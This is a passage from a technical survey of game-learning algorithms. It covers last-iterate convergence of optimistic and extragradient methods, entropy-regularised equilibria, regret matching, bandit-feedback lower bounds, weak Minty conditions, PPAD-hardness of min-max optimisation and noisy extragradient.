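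We can delay the bad round as long as we like by making δ smaller, so no bound that depends only on the number of moves and rounds can hold for all payoff matrices with entries between 0 and 1 and still tend to zero. The theorem covers optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader methods, which choose each strategy from the running total of losses plus a penalty. The penalty may be entropy (which gives multiplicative weights), squared length, or a sum of logarithms. The proof uses a constant step size, and Cai and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the steps would not help.

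This result does not apply to projected optimistic gradient. When the probability of row 1 reaches 1, the projection discards any further push in that direction. Row 1 therefore builds up no lead, and the player starts using row 2 as soon as it becomes better. Both methods use squared length, and they differ only in that projected optimistic gradient stores a point that stays within the boundary, while the other method stores a total that can go far past it.

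### Last, random and best iterates

In this game the optimistic trajectory passes close to the equilibrium before it overshoots, so the best iterate can be good even when the last is not. Cai and colleagues worked out how good the best iterate is. They also studied the random iterate, which is drawn uniformly from the rounds of the run. Its expected gap is the average gap over all rounds.

| Iterate | Projected optimistic gradient | Optimistic multiplicative weights |
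|---|---|---|
| Last | Order 1/√T | No rate that holds for all games |
| Random | Order 1/√T | No faster than 1/log T |
| Best | Order 1/√T | At most order T^(−1/6), for 2×2 games with a fully mixed equilibrium |

A randomly chosen iterate does badly because the gap stays at a constant size for a block of about 1/δ rounds. The block begins after at most about (1/δ) log(1/δ) rounds, so when it ends, it makes up at least a fraction of order 1/log(1/δ) of the run. Bringing the average gap down to ε can therefore take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε.

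The bound on the best iterate combines two estimates. Early in the run, some iterate has a gap of order δ. Later, the average gap is at most of order T^(−1/4)δ^(−1/2), which is small unless δ is very small. The worst case is δ = T^(−1/6), where the two estimates are equal, so the best iterate's gap is at most of order T^(−1/6). Whether this rate extends to larger games is open.

There is also a way to keep multiplicative weights and still get a good last iterate, which Cai and colleagues published in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Each player runs the algorithm privately but plays the running average of its strategies. In round t each player sees the loss vector ℓ_t against the opponent's average, and can compute

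tℓ_t − (t − 1)ℓ_{t−1}.

Each player plays the average of the strategies its private algorithm has produced. Because losses are linear in the opponent's probabilities, each player can recover from the observed losses the exact loss vector against the opponent's private strategy in round t. The two private algorithms therefore run as if they were playing each other directly, and the gap of the averaged strategies shrinks as 1/T. The method works only if both players use it and, like other averaging, does not carry over to network weights.

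### Regularised equilibria

Another way to make the players forget is to change the game slightly. The entropy of a mixed strategy, H(x) = −Σ x_i ln x_i, is largest when all moves are equally likely. Adding a reward for entropy with strength τ > 0 gives the min-max problem

f(x, y) − τH(x) + τH(y).

The added terms make the loss strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, so the new game has exactly one equilibrium. There each player chooses

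x_i ∝ exp(−ℓ_i/τ),

where ℓ_i is the loss of move i against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this quantal response equilibrium in 1995 as a model of people whose estimates of their payoffs contain random errors. Better moves are more likely, but no move has probability zero.

Regularisation shifts the equilibrium away from that of the original game. In the row-and-column game with δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the first player chooses row 1 with probability 0.897 instead of 0.990, and the second chooses column 1 with probability 0.281 instead of 0.495. The gap of this pair in the original game is about 0.05, within the general bound of τ(ln n + ln m), which is 0.14 here.

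Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, start from a step in which the players respond to each other's next strategies. With η = 1/τ it would reach the regularised equilibrium at once, but like the proximal point step it requires solving an equation. Their predictive update approximates it with a trial step:

w_i ∝ z_i^(1 − ητ) exp(−ηF_i(z)),

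z⁺_i ∝ z_i^(1 − ητ) exp(−ηF_i(w)).

F is the operator of the original game, and the entropy term appears only through the exponent 1 − ητ. Ordinary mirror-prox would also evaluate the entropy term at the look-ahead point. Omitting that step simplifies both the formula and the proof.

Because of the exponent, a loss from k rounds ago has weight (1 − ητ)^k, which follows from taking logarithms and unrolling the recursion. With η = τ = 0.1, this weight halves every 69 rounds, while optimistic multiplicative weights never reduces the weight of past losses.

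Let z_τ be the regularised equilibrium and M the largest absolute payoff. For η up to 1/(τ + 2M), Cen and colleagues prove that

KL(z_τ, z_t) ≤ (1 − ητ)^t KL(z_τ, z₀).

The rate has no hidden constants. With M = 1, τ = 0.01 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves every 139 rounds. The number of moves affects the bound only through the starting divergence, which is at most ln n + ln m when both players start from uniform strategies. A version that reuses old losses needs only one loss vector per round and has the same kind of guarantee, with a step size about half as large.

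To find an approximate equilibrium of the original game with gap ε, one sets τ = ε/(4(ln n + ln m)) and runs the method for about M/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The last iterate then converges at the same 1/T rate as the best averages, even if the original equilibrium is not unique. If τ is too large for the desired accuracy, the method converges quickly to the wrong point, and if it is too small, it converges slowly. Reducing τ in stages removes the need to choose the final accuracy in advance.

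### Harmonic games

The spiral of plain multiplicative weights depends on the identity F(z)·(z − z*) = 0, which holds in harmonic games, a much wider class than zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. A game is harmonic if each player's moves can be given positive weights such that, at every combination of moves, the players' gains from switching to each of their moves, multiplied by those moves' weights, sum to zero across all players.

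Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with all weights equal to 1. Suppose the first player plays rock and the second plays paper. The first player would gain 1 by switching to paper and 2 by switching to scissors, a total change of 3. The second player would lose 1 by switching to rock and 2 by switching to scissors, a total change of −3. At a tie, each player has one switch that gains 1 and one that loses 1.

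Harmonic games can have many players, and the players' losses need not add up to a constant. The games' operators are generally not monotone, so Korpelevich's theorem does not apply, but a weighted version of the identity still holds. Lazarsfeld and colleagues used it to prove that optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularised-leader converge to an equilibrium in these games. The divergence from the equilibrium after t rounds is at most a constant times exp(−γη²t), where both the constant and γ > 0 depend on the game. The theorem requires a mild condition on the game, which always holds when each player's loss is a sum of separate two-player games. It covers games with several equilibria and identifies which one the players reach from a given start.

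In harmonic games built from two-player interactions, the plain versions of these methods move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. This result is consistent with the slow example of 2024, which is a harmonic game, because the example's γ becomes very small as δ shrinks.

### Regret matching

Programs that solve poker mostly use regret matching. For each move, the player keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the player's actual play. The next strategy plays each move with probability proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative. Regret matching⁺, a variant, resets negative totals to zero after every round, so a move that did badly long ago can return quickly. Cai and colleagues point out that regret matching corresponds to follow-the-regularised-leader and regret matching⁺ to projected gradient steps. This fits the experience that regret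 matching⁺ works much better on large games, despite similar regret guarantees.

Resetting is not enough for last-iterate convergence, because regret matching⁺ can cycle forever on a game with three moves per player. Earlier proofs of linear convergence altered the method, for example by restarting it occasionally. Li and Huang (2026) analysed an unaltered extragradient version in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* This version has no step size to tune, and multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change its behaviour.

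In this version the effective step size is 1/N, where N is the length of the vector of totals. When the vector is long, adding one round's regrets barely changes its direction, so the probabilities change little. A trial step usually changes N too, but here the player keeps N fixed by subtracting the same constant from every total. The real step can only increase N. Li and Huang prove that N always converges to a finite limit, so the step size also converges on its own, and that the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game.

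Their linear rate is local and needs a unique equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the set of moves in use stops changing after one round. This leaves a bilinear game whose matrix B consists of the payoffs for those moves minus the value of the game. The method converges linearly if the final step size is below 1/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of B. This is also the step-size limit for extragradient on unconstrained bilinear games. The proof doesn't show that the final step size falls below 1/σ, but a final step size above 1/σ would be unstable. In 216 random games, the final state could be resolved numerically in 184, and all of these met the condition. The median ratio between the predicted and measured rates was 1.000.

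The growth of N also measures progress. Near the equilibrium, N² increases each round in proportion to the square of the gap, up to fixed factors. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions of poker, a similar quantity followed the gap closely, with correlations of 0.998 and 0.997 on logarithmic scales. Monitoring this quantity took 126 times fewer computations of a best opponent on Kuhn, and 64 times fewer on Leduc, than checking the gap every round.

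### A longer trial step

The trial step of mirror-prox can also be much longer than the real one. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) studies such a method, the "forward looking best response multiplicative weights update". The trial step uses a large step size ξ, so each player moves almost to the best reply to the opponent's current strategy, while the real step uses a small step size η.

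If both players start at (½, ¼, ¼) in rock-paper-scissors, a very large ξ moves them both to pure paper. Against paper, rock has a loss of 1, paper 0 and scissors −1. With η = 0.1, the real step then reduces each player's KL divergence from 0.057 to 0.035, while a mirror-prox step with the same η reduces it by less than 0.0002.

The proof shows that the KL divergence falls in every round in which the gap is clearly larger than 4η, and the gap shrinks geometrically down to that level. If the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough, geometric convergence continues to the exact equilibrium. As with optimistic multiplicative weights, the rate depends on the game, so the theory does not show which of the two is faster. In the experiments the method matched the projected optimistic gradient method and sometimes beat it. However, Fasoulakis and colleagues also prove that the method is not no-regret,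 so it can keep losing against an opponent who does not cooperate.

### When players see only their own payoffs

All of these methods assume that a player learns the expected loss of every move, including those not played. In a repeated game this is often unrealistic. With bandit feedback, each player draws one move, plays it, and sees only the resulting payoff, which may be noisy.

When a player sees only the loss of the move it chose, a standard way to estimate the full loss vector is to divide that loss by the move's probability and enter zero for every other move. This estimate is right on average, but it can be very large for rare moves. If a move has probability 0.001, an observed loss of 1 becomes an estimate of 1,000. Learning about rare moves also requires playing them, which can conflict with a last-iterate guarantee because that requires play close to equilibrium in every round.

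This conflict does little harm to averages, for which ordinary no-regret methods reach a gap of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds. The first last-iterate result, in 2023, gave a rate of t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) on average over runs. Work in 2025 improved the high-probability rate to t^(−1/5). Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that if the players cannot see each other's moves, no method can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than order t^(−1/4) with high probability or t^(−1/3) on average.

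The proof uses a game with two moves each, in which the first player loses one unit with these probabilities:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first player's best strategy depends on whether ε is positive or negative, which the first player does not know. With ε = 0.03 the first player should choose row 1 with probability 0.55, and with ε = −0.03 with probability 0.46. The second player should mix evenly in both cases. But against an even mixture both rows lose exactly half the time whatever ε is, so the first player learns nothing about its sign. The closer the second player gets to an even mixture, the less the first player learns.

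Suppose the second player's probabilities are off by d in a round. That round then gives the first player evidence of order d²ε² about the sign of ε. If every strategy must have a gap of order t^(−a), then d must be that small, and the first player must be able to detect an ε of the same size. The total evidence after t rounds is about t × t^(−2a) × t^(−2a), which stays above a constant only if a is at most 1/4. If only the average gap over the rounds must be of order t^(−a), the second player may deliberately play badly in a fraction t^(−a) of rounds. The evidence is then about t × t^(−a) × t^(−2a), which allows a = 1/3. A guarantee for the average iterate puts no such limit on d, and the same calculation gives a = 1/2.

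Two methods from the same paper reach these rates, but one needs the players to share a random number so that they explore in the same rounds, and the other is guaranteed to do so only near a chosen final round. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes these restrictions. Its method is mirror descent with the penalty −Σ ln x_i in place of entropy. The method also adds this penalty to the game itself, as in a regularised equilibrium. The penalty's strength falls roughly as t^(−1/4), and the step size falls as t^(−3/4).

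The logarithmic penalty grows steeply as a probability approaches zero. Measured in the distance it defines, the noisy loss estimate has length at most 2 for each pair of strategies, however rare the chosen move. Earlier proofs tracked the distance between play and a regularised equilibrium, which moves as the penalty fades. The new proof tracks the size of the regularised operator, much like the residual arguments for extragradient. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in all rounds simultaneously, which matches the lower bound.

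*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same rate for bilinear games on general bounded convex sets. The players play running averages, as in the trick described above, but they see the expected payoff of the strategies they chose rather than the result of one random draw.

### When opponents' moves are visible

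The barrier disappears if each player also sees what the other played. The first player in the lower-bound game could then record how often row 1 loses against each column separately, and an even mixture would provide good data for both. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability in this setting. Both moves are known, for example, when a program plays itself or when a system asks a person to compare two of its answers.

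Seeing the moves does not make the problem easy. A single player gets data about an option by choosing it, but in a two-player game, judging whether a pair of moves is an equilibrium requires data about deviations from it, which may be bad to play. Hait and colleagues give a game with three moves each in which the gap at one pair depends on an unknown small number ε. Only two other pairs provide data about ε, and both have gaps above 1, so a method that drops bad-looking moves early never collects the data needed to estimate ε. Their method therefore never drops a move. It repeatedly estimates the whole payoff matrix, solves the estimated game with a logarithmic penalty, and plays the solution for a block of rounds twice as long as the previous one.

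Their bound on the gap is of order d²/√t, where d is the number of moves per player. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang (2026) improved this to √(d/t), which is the best possible up to logarithms. Zhang also worked out the dependence on d for the payoff-only method with the logarithmic penalty, whose gap is of order d²t^(−1/4). With ten moves per player and a target gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the payoff-only method needs 10¹² rounds, while the method that observes the opponent's moves needs 1,000.

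| Feedback | Iterate | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Average | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Own payoffs, 2023 | Last, high probability | t^(−1/8) | 100,000,000 times |
| Own payoffs, 2025 | Last, high probability | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| Own payoffs, best possible | Last, high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Own payoffs, best possible | Last, on average over runs | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
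| Own payoffs and opponent's moves | Last, high probability | t^(−1/2) | 100 times |

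## When the game is not monotone

Neural networks have losses that are neither convex nor concave, so training them generally gives games with non-monotone operators, which the convergence theorems above do not cover. Some of the theory still holds under weaker conditions, because Korpelevich's proof uses monotonicity only to show that F(w)·(w − z*) ≥ 0 at the trial point w. Without any such condition, any method can need exponentially many steps to find even an approximate solution.

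### Local equilibria

A game with non-convex losses may have no equilibrium, and finding one can be as hard as finding the global minimum of an arbitrary function. Researchers therefore look for local equilibria. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) defines an (ε, δ) local equilibrium as a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of δ or less.

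For example, let f(x, y) = x³ − 3x − y². At (1, 0) the second player has no better choice. The first player's loss is −2, and lowering it requires moving past x = −2, more than 3 units away. The point is therefore a local equilibrium for δ up to 3, even with ε = 0, although the first player could reduce the loss without limit by moving far enough. For any f whose gradient is never longer than G, a move of length δ changes f by at most Gδ, so every point is a local equilibrium when δ ≤ ε/G.

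Most theorems aim at something weaker, a point that approximately solves the variational inequality. There, neither player can improve by more than ε to first order, but curvature may still allow a gain. Consider

f(x, y) = xy − 0.1x² + 0.1y²,

with operator F(x, y) = (y − 0.2x, −x − 0.2y). This is zero only at the origin. Yet the first player, who minimises, gains 0.1δ² by moving a distance δ from the origin, and so does the second player.

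### Conditions weaker than monotonicity

The Minty condition requires that some point z* satisfy F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z, so the direction −F(z) never points away from z*. For example, a single player who minimises ln(1 + x²) has the gradient 2x/(1 + x²), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls to 0.6 at x = 3, so it is not monotone. But the gradient always has the same sign as x, so the Minty condition holds with z* = 0.

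The game xy − 0.1x² + 0.1y² fails the condition. If F is continuous, any z* that satisfies the Minty condition also solves the variational inequality, which leaves only the origin, and there F(z)·z = −0.2‖z‖². The violation is mild, however. Since ‖F(z)‖² = 1.04‖z‖², the product equals −0.192‖F(z)‖². Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, call a problem weak Minty if some solution z* satisfies

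F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² for every z.

The example has ρ = 0.385. Negative comonotonicity requires the same inequality to hold between every pair of points, not only between each point and one solution.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | (F(u) − F(v))·(u − v) ≥ 0 for all u, v | xy |
| Minty | F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for all z and some z* | Minimising ln(1 + x²) |
| Negatively comonotone | (F(u) − F(v))·(u − v) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(u) − F(v)‖² for all u, v | xy − 0.1x² + 0.1y² |
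| Weak Minty | F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² for all z and some solution z* | The last two examples played side by side |

If a solution exists, monotonicity implies each of the other three conditions, and each of those implies weak Minty. Neither the Minty condition nor negative comonotonicity implies the other. The game xy − 0.1x² + 0.1y² is negatively comonotone but not Minty. The loss ln(1 + x²) is Minty but not negatively comonotone, because just past x = 1 its gradient has negative slopes arbitrarily close to zero, which no value of ρ allows. Diakonikolas and colleagues found a von Neumann ratio game, a simple two-player reinforcement-learning problem, that satisfies only the weak Minty condition.

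Under the Minty condition, the main inequality in Korpelevich's proof still holds for that one z*, so the trial steps shrink to zero and every limit point of the iterates solves the variational inequality. The bound on the best iterate also still holds. The last-iterate rates are no longer guaranteed, because their proofs apply monotonicity to successive points z and z⁺.

### EG+: a long trial step and a short real step

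EG+, the method that Diakonikolas and colleagues propose, is extragradient with two different step sizes:

w = z − γF(z),

z⁺ = z − ηF(w), with η < γ.

On xy − 0.1x² + 0.1y², ordinary extragradient diverges for every step size. From (1, 1), a trial step of 0.8 leads to (0.36, 1.96), where F is (1.888, −0.752). A real step of 0.8 leads to (−0.51, 1.60) and increases the distance to the origin from 1.41 to 1.68. A real step of 0.4 in the same direction leads to (0.24, 1.30) and reduces the distance to 1.32.

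To see why this works in general, expand the square of the real step:

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2ηF(w)·(z − z*) + η²‖F(w)‖².

Split z − z* into (w − z*) + (z − w). The weak Minty condition bounds F(w)·(w − z*) below by −(ρ/2)‖F(w)‖². The other part, F(w)·(z − w), is γF(w)·F(z), which equals

(γ/2)(‖F(w)‖² + ‖F(z)‖² − ‖F(z) − F(w)‖²).

If γ ≤ 1/L, the Lipschitz bound makes the last term at most ‖F(z)‖², so this part is at least (γ/2)‖F(w)‖². Putting the pieces together,

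‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η(γ − ρ − η)‖F(w)‖².

A longer trial step γ adds to the progress, while the violation ρ and the length η of the real step subtract from it. The distance to z* therefore falls whenever η < γ − ρ. In the example, with γ = 1/L = 0.98, this allows any η below 0.596. If the two steps are equal, this bound does not guarantee progress for any positive ρ.

Diakonikolas and colleagues use γ = 1/L and η = 1/(2L). For ρ below 1/(4L), they prove that after k + 1 steps the smallest squared residual among the trial points is at most

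2L‖z₀ − z*‖² / ((k + 1)(1/(4L) − ρ)).

With L = 1 and a starting distance of 1, the bound is 8/(k + 1) for ρ = 0 and 40/(k + 1) for ρ = 0.2. The guarantee covers the best iterate, or one drawn at random, but not the last. The condition has to hold only within 2‖z₀ − z*‖ of the solution, because the iterates never leave that region.

The limit 1/(4L) is stricter than necessary. In the example, ρ = 0.385 is well above the limit of 0.245, but EG+ with the prescribed steps still multiplies the distance by 0.933 per step. *Escaping limit cycles* (2023) extends the method to constrained problems and, in the notation used here, raises the limit to 1/L, with a counterexample showing that the result is tight. The inequality above gives the same limit, since γ can be at most 1/L and η can be as small as we like. However, progress per step vanishes as ρ approaches the limit.

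The same paper adds a line search for the trial step. The derivation needs ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ ‖z − w‖/γ only at the two points z and w, so γ can be well above 1/L where F changes slowly. The condition on ρ then relaxes to ρ < γ. Eventually the search always accepts trial steps close to 1/‖J‖, where J is the Jacobian at the current point.

Böhm (2022), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, asks whether the optimistic method can match these guarantees with one gradient per round. On the example, with a trial step of 0.5 and a real step of 0.1, it converges almost as fast as EG+. In the long run, the distance is multiplied by 0.970 per gradient, compared with 0.966 for EG+.

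### A polynomial-time algorithm under the Minty condition

For all these methods, the number of steps grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm whose running time under the Minty condition is polynomial in the number of variables d and in log(1/ε).

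The algorithm is a version of the ellipsoid method. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains every point satisfying the Minty condition, and it tests whether the ellipsoid's centre a solves the variational inequality to accuracy ε. If a fails the test, the algorithm uses the fact that F(a)·(a − z*) ≥ 0 for every Minty point z*, so all of these points lie on one side of a plane through a. It cuts away the other side and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

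The set of Minty points may be a single point, which has no volume, so the usual argument that the ellipsoid's volume cannot shrink forever does not apply. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary ellipsoid method fails. They fix this with an extragradient step, computing the trial point w = P(a − F(a)/(2L)) and cutting with F(w) instead of F(a). The calculation in Korpelevich's proof then gives F(w)·(a − z*) ≥ c for a fixed positive number c of order ε². Every cut therefore leaves a margin around the Minty points, so the ellipsoid always contains a small ball, and the algorithm must find an approximate solution before the ellipsoid's volume falls below that of the ball.

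For d = 100, a region of radius 10, and both L and the largest length of F equal to 1, the algorithm's iteration limit is about 1.5 million for ε = 0.01 and 1.9 million for ε = 0.0001. A method whose number of steps grows as 1/ε² would need 10,000 times as many steps for the same improvement. However, the algorithm's number of iterations grows roughly as d², and each iteration updates a d × d matrix. For a network with a million weights, that matrix has 10¹² entries, so the algorithm shows what is computable in principle but is not a practical way to train networks.

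The algorithm also tolerates a very small weak Minty violation, and it finds equilibria of harmonic games, which satisfy a weighted version of the Minty condition with equality. Deciding whether the condition holds is coNP-complete, so an efficient test is unlikely to exist, but users do not need to know whether it holds. If the algorithm fails, it can return a certificate that no Minty point exists. The certificate is a set of weights on the trial points w for which the weighted average of F(w)·(z − w) is positive for every allowed z. If z were a Minty point, every term in that average would be zero or negative.

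### Cycles that contain no solution

Extragradient escapes the circles of the xy game, but a small change to the game can trap it. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

for a small ε > 0. The only stationary point is the origin. The added term pushes y away from zero when |y| is below 1 and back towards zero when it is above 1. For very small steps, the squared distance r² from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, this is ε(r² − ¾r⁴), which is positive for r² below 4/3 and negative above it. Play therefore settles on a cycle of radius about 1.15, whether it starts inside or outside.

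Hsieh and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent, the proximal point method, extragradient and the optimistic method all follow the same path in the long run if their step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate. The methods differ only by corrections proportional to the step size, which shrink along with it. If the limiting path has an attracting cycle, all four methods converge to it with high probability when started nearby. These results still hold if the players take turns updating or if each new point is averaged with the previous one.

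The shrinking steps matter in this example. Extragradient's inward pull on the xy part is about ηr² per unit of time, where one step counts as a time of η. This pull balances the outward push at a squared radius of about (4/3)(1 − η/ε). With exact gradients and a constant step somewhat larger than ε, the cycle disappears and extragradient spirals into the origin. The origin is a poor outcome, however, because the second player's payoff has a minimum there.

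In another example, a stationary point near (0.08, 0.4) attracts every run that starts close to it. An unstable cycle surrounds this point, and runs that start outside the cycle move away from it and end on a second cycle further out. Adam, the adaptive method most people use to train networks, also failed on both games. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that bilinear games may be poor test problems for GAN methods, because exact cycles like those of xy almost never survive a small perturbation.

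### PPAD-hardness

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. Its defining problem concerns a huge network of arrows in which every node has at most one arrow in and at most one out, so the network is made up of separate paths and loops. Two short programs define the network. One computes the node after any given node, and the other computes the node before it. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other start or end of a path. One must exist, because a finite path that starts must also end. Following the arrows eventually finds one, but if nodes have names of 100 binary digits, the path can have about 10³⁰ nodes.

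PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into this one, including the search for a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, and researchers generally believe none exists. Finding an approximate min-max solution is in PPAD because such solutions are approximate fixed points of the projected gradient step.

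Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), proved that finding them is also PPAD-hard when the players are jointly constrained, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Their proof starts from a discrete colouring problem. Bernasconi and colleagues later found a shorter one, which starts from a variational inequality with a linear operator F on a cube. This problem is already PPAD-hard, but F need not be the operator of any zero-sum game. They therefore build the game

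f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x)

and require x and y to be nearly equal. The second player's loss gradient is exactly F(x). The first player's is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the constraint keeps small. Both players therefore face almost the same F, and a solution of the game solves the original variational inequality.

This proof depends on the joint constraint. Its function f is linear, and therefore concave, in y, and known algorithms find local solutions to such games in polynomial time when each player chooses from its own fixed set. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard with separate fixed sets if f is neither convex in x nor concave in y. In their game, each variable can take any value between 0 and 1.

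Without the constraint, nothing keeps x close to y. If one player gains from staying close to the other, the other gains from moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni use this to encode a logical circuit whose consistent assignments are PPAD-hard to find. Each node becomes a pair of numbers, one per player, and has value 1 if the two are far apart and 0 if they are nearly equal. The payoff contains a term for each node, which is the product of two functions. The first computes the node's correct value from the nodes that feed into it. The second depends only on the node's own pair and is designed to drive the two numbers apart. When the correct value is 0, the product is 0 and the rest of the payoff forces the numbers together.

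Two difficulties remain. First, the pair for one node also affects the terms of the nodes it feeds into, which gives the players unwanted incentives. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make many copies of each pair and give each copy a penalty or reward of a different strength for its numbers being apart, which nearly cancels the unwanted incentive in some copies. Second, no function can always drive the numbers apart, because a fixed-point argument shows that some equilibrium with equal numbers must exist. They therefore build the function from (x − y)·F, so that finding such an equilibrium means solving a PPAD-hard variational inequality. Every solution of the game then yields either a consistent circuit or a solution of that inequality.

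This result assumes that PPAD has no fast algorithms. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed that assumption for algorithms that learn about f only by evaluating it and its gradient at chosen points. They added to the circuit a gate whose rule the algorithm can discover only through such evaluations. The number of evaluations must then grow exponentially with a power of d, even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between them. In minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to find an approximate stationary point of any smooth non-convex function, whatever the dimension.

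### What hardness implies for training

By the last theorem, no method that uses only losses and gradients, including extragradient and its successors, can reach an approximate stationary point of every smooth game in a polynomial number of steps, however it is tuned. A proof that such a method converges this quickly on GANs would therefore have to use some property of GAN losses that general games lack.

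Bernasconi and Castiglioni present hardness as a fundamental reason people have trouble training GANs, but their theorem does not establish this. The hard games encode circuits chosen to defeat any algorithm, and the proof gives no reason to expect such circuits in the loss of an image generator. Hsieh and colleagues are more careful. They say it is an open question whether their cycles occur in large-scale training, and they do not claim that cycles are the main cause of GAN failures.

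The lower bound on evaluations also applies to an accuracy that becomes finer as the number of variables grows. It does not establish how hard it is to reach a fixed, coarse accuracy, which may be enough for training. Worst-case results do not describe typical games either.

Starting close to a good solution also avoids the difficulty. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of F at a stationary point has a positive real part, the methods that Hsieh and colleagues study converge to it with high probability from a close enough start, provided the steps are small. In *On the Convergence of Single-Call Stochastic Extra-Gradient Methods*, Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues prove that the last iterate of the optimistic method with noisy gradients converges at a rate of order 1/t near solutions that satisfy a similar curvature condition. The hard part is getting close enough to such a point.

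Structure can also make a problem easy without any form of the Minty condition. In *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) show that variational inequalities with a linear operator, which are PPAD-hard on a cube, can be solved in polynomial time on a Euclidean ball. A solution on the surface of the ball must satisfy −F(z) = λz for some λ ≥ 0, so the algorithm can search over λ alone. With a quadratic operator, the problem is PPAD-hard even on the ball.

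## Noisy gradients and very large problems

Most of the guarantees above assume exact gradients. When a loss is an average over a million training examples, computing an exact gradient takes a pass over all of them, so people use a random sample instead, which gives a gradient that is right on average but noisy. Noise hurts extragradient more than it hurts ordinary minimisation, because when steps are small, the trial step creates only a weak pull towards the solution.

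### Noise on f(x, y) = xy

Let the trial step have size γ and use F(z) + a, and let the real step have size η and use F(w) + b. The errors a and b are independent, with mean zero and mean squared length σ². On xy, F is linear and F(F(z)) = −z, so

z⁺ = (1 − ηγ)z − ηF(z) + ηγF(a) − ηb.

The errors average to zero, and the expected squared distance after the step is

((1 − ηγ)² + η²)‖z‖² + η²(1 + γ²)σ².

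When both extragradient steps have size η, each iteration removes a fraction η² − η⁴ of the squared distance to the equilibrium, and noise adds η²(1 + η²)σ² on average. Both amounts are of order η², so smaller steps cannot bring the expected squared distance close to zero. It settles at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is 1.67σ² at η = 0.5 and 1.02σ² at η = 0.1. Gradient descent on ½‖z‖² settles at ησ²/(2 − η), which is 0.05σ² at η = 0.1 and approaches zero as η does.

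Shrinking the step size over time also fails on xy. If the squares of the step sizes have an infinite sum, the expected squared distance to the solution tends to σ². If the sum is finite, the steps together reduce the distance too little for the players to reach the solution. Using the same error in both steps makes no difference on this game, because F(a) is perpendicular to a.

### One sample or two

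Using the same sample for the trial step and the real step does matter when the sample changes the game itself. *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Yoon and Loizou, 2026) studies two pairs of losses, each pair averaging to xy. In each round, the method draws one loss from the pair at random for the trial step, then either reuses it for the real step or draws again.

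| Pair of losses | Sampling | Typical change in distance per step, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3xy and −xy | Shared | 0.976 |
| 3xy and −xy | Independent | 1.014 |
| x² + xy − y² and −x² + xy + y² | Shared | 1.015 |
| x² + xy − y² and −x² + xy + y² | Independent | 0.974 |

Yoon and Loizou prove that, with a step size of 1/√(k + 1) at step k, independent sampling diverges with probability one on the first pair, and shared sampling diverges with probability one on the second.

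If M is the matrix of the trial sample's operator and N that of the real sample's, one step gives

z⁺ = z − ηNz + η²NMz.

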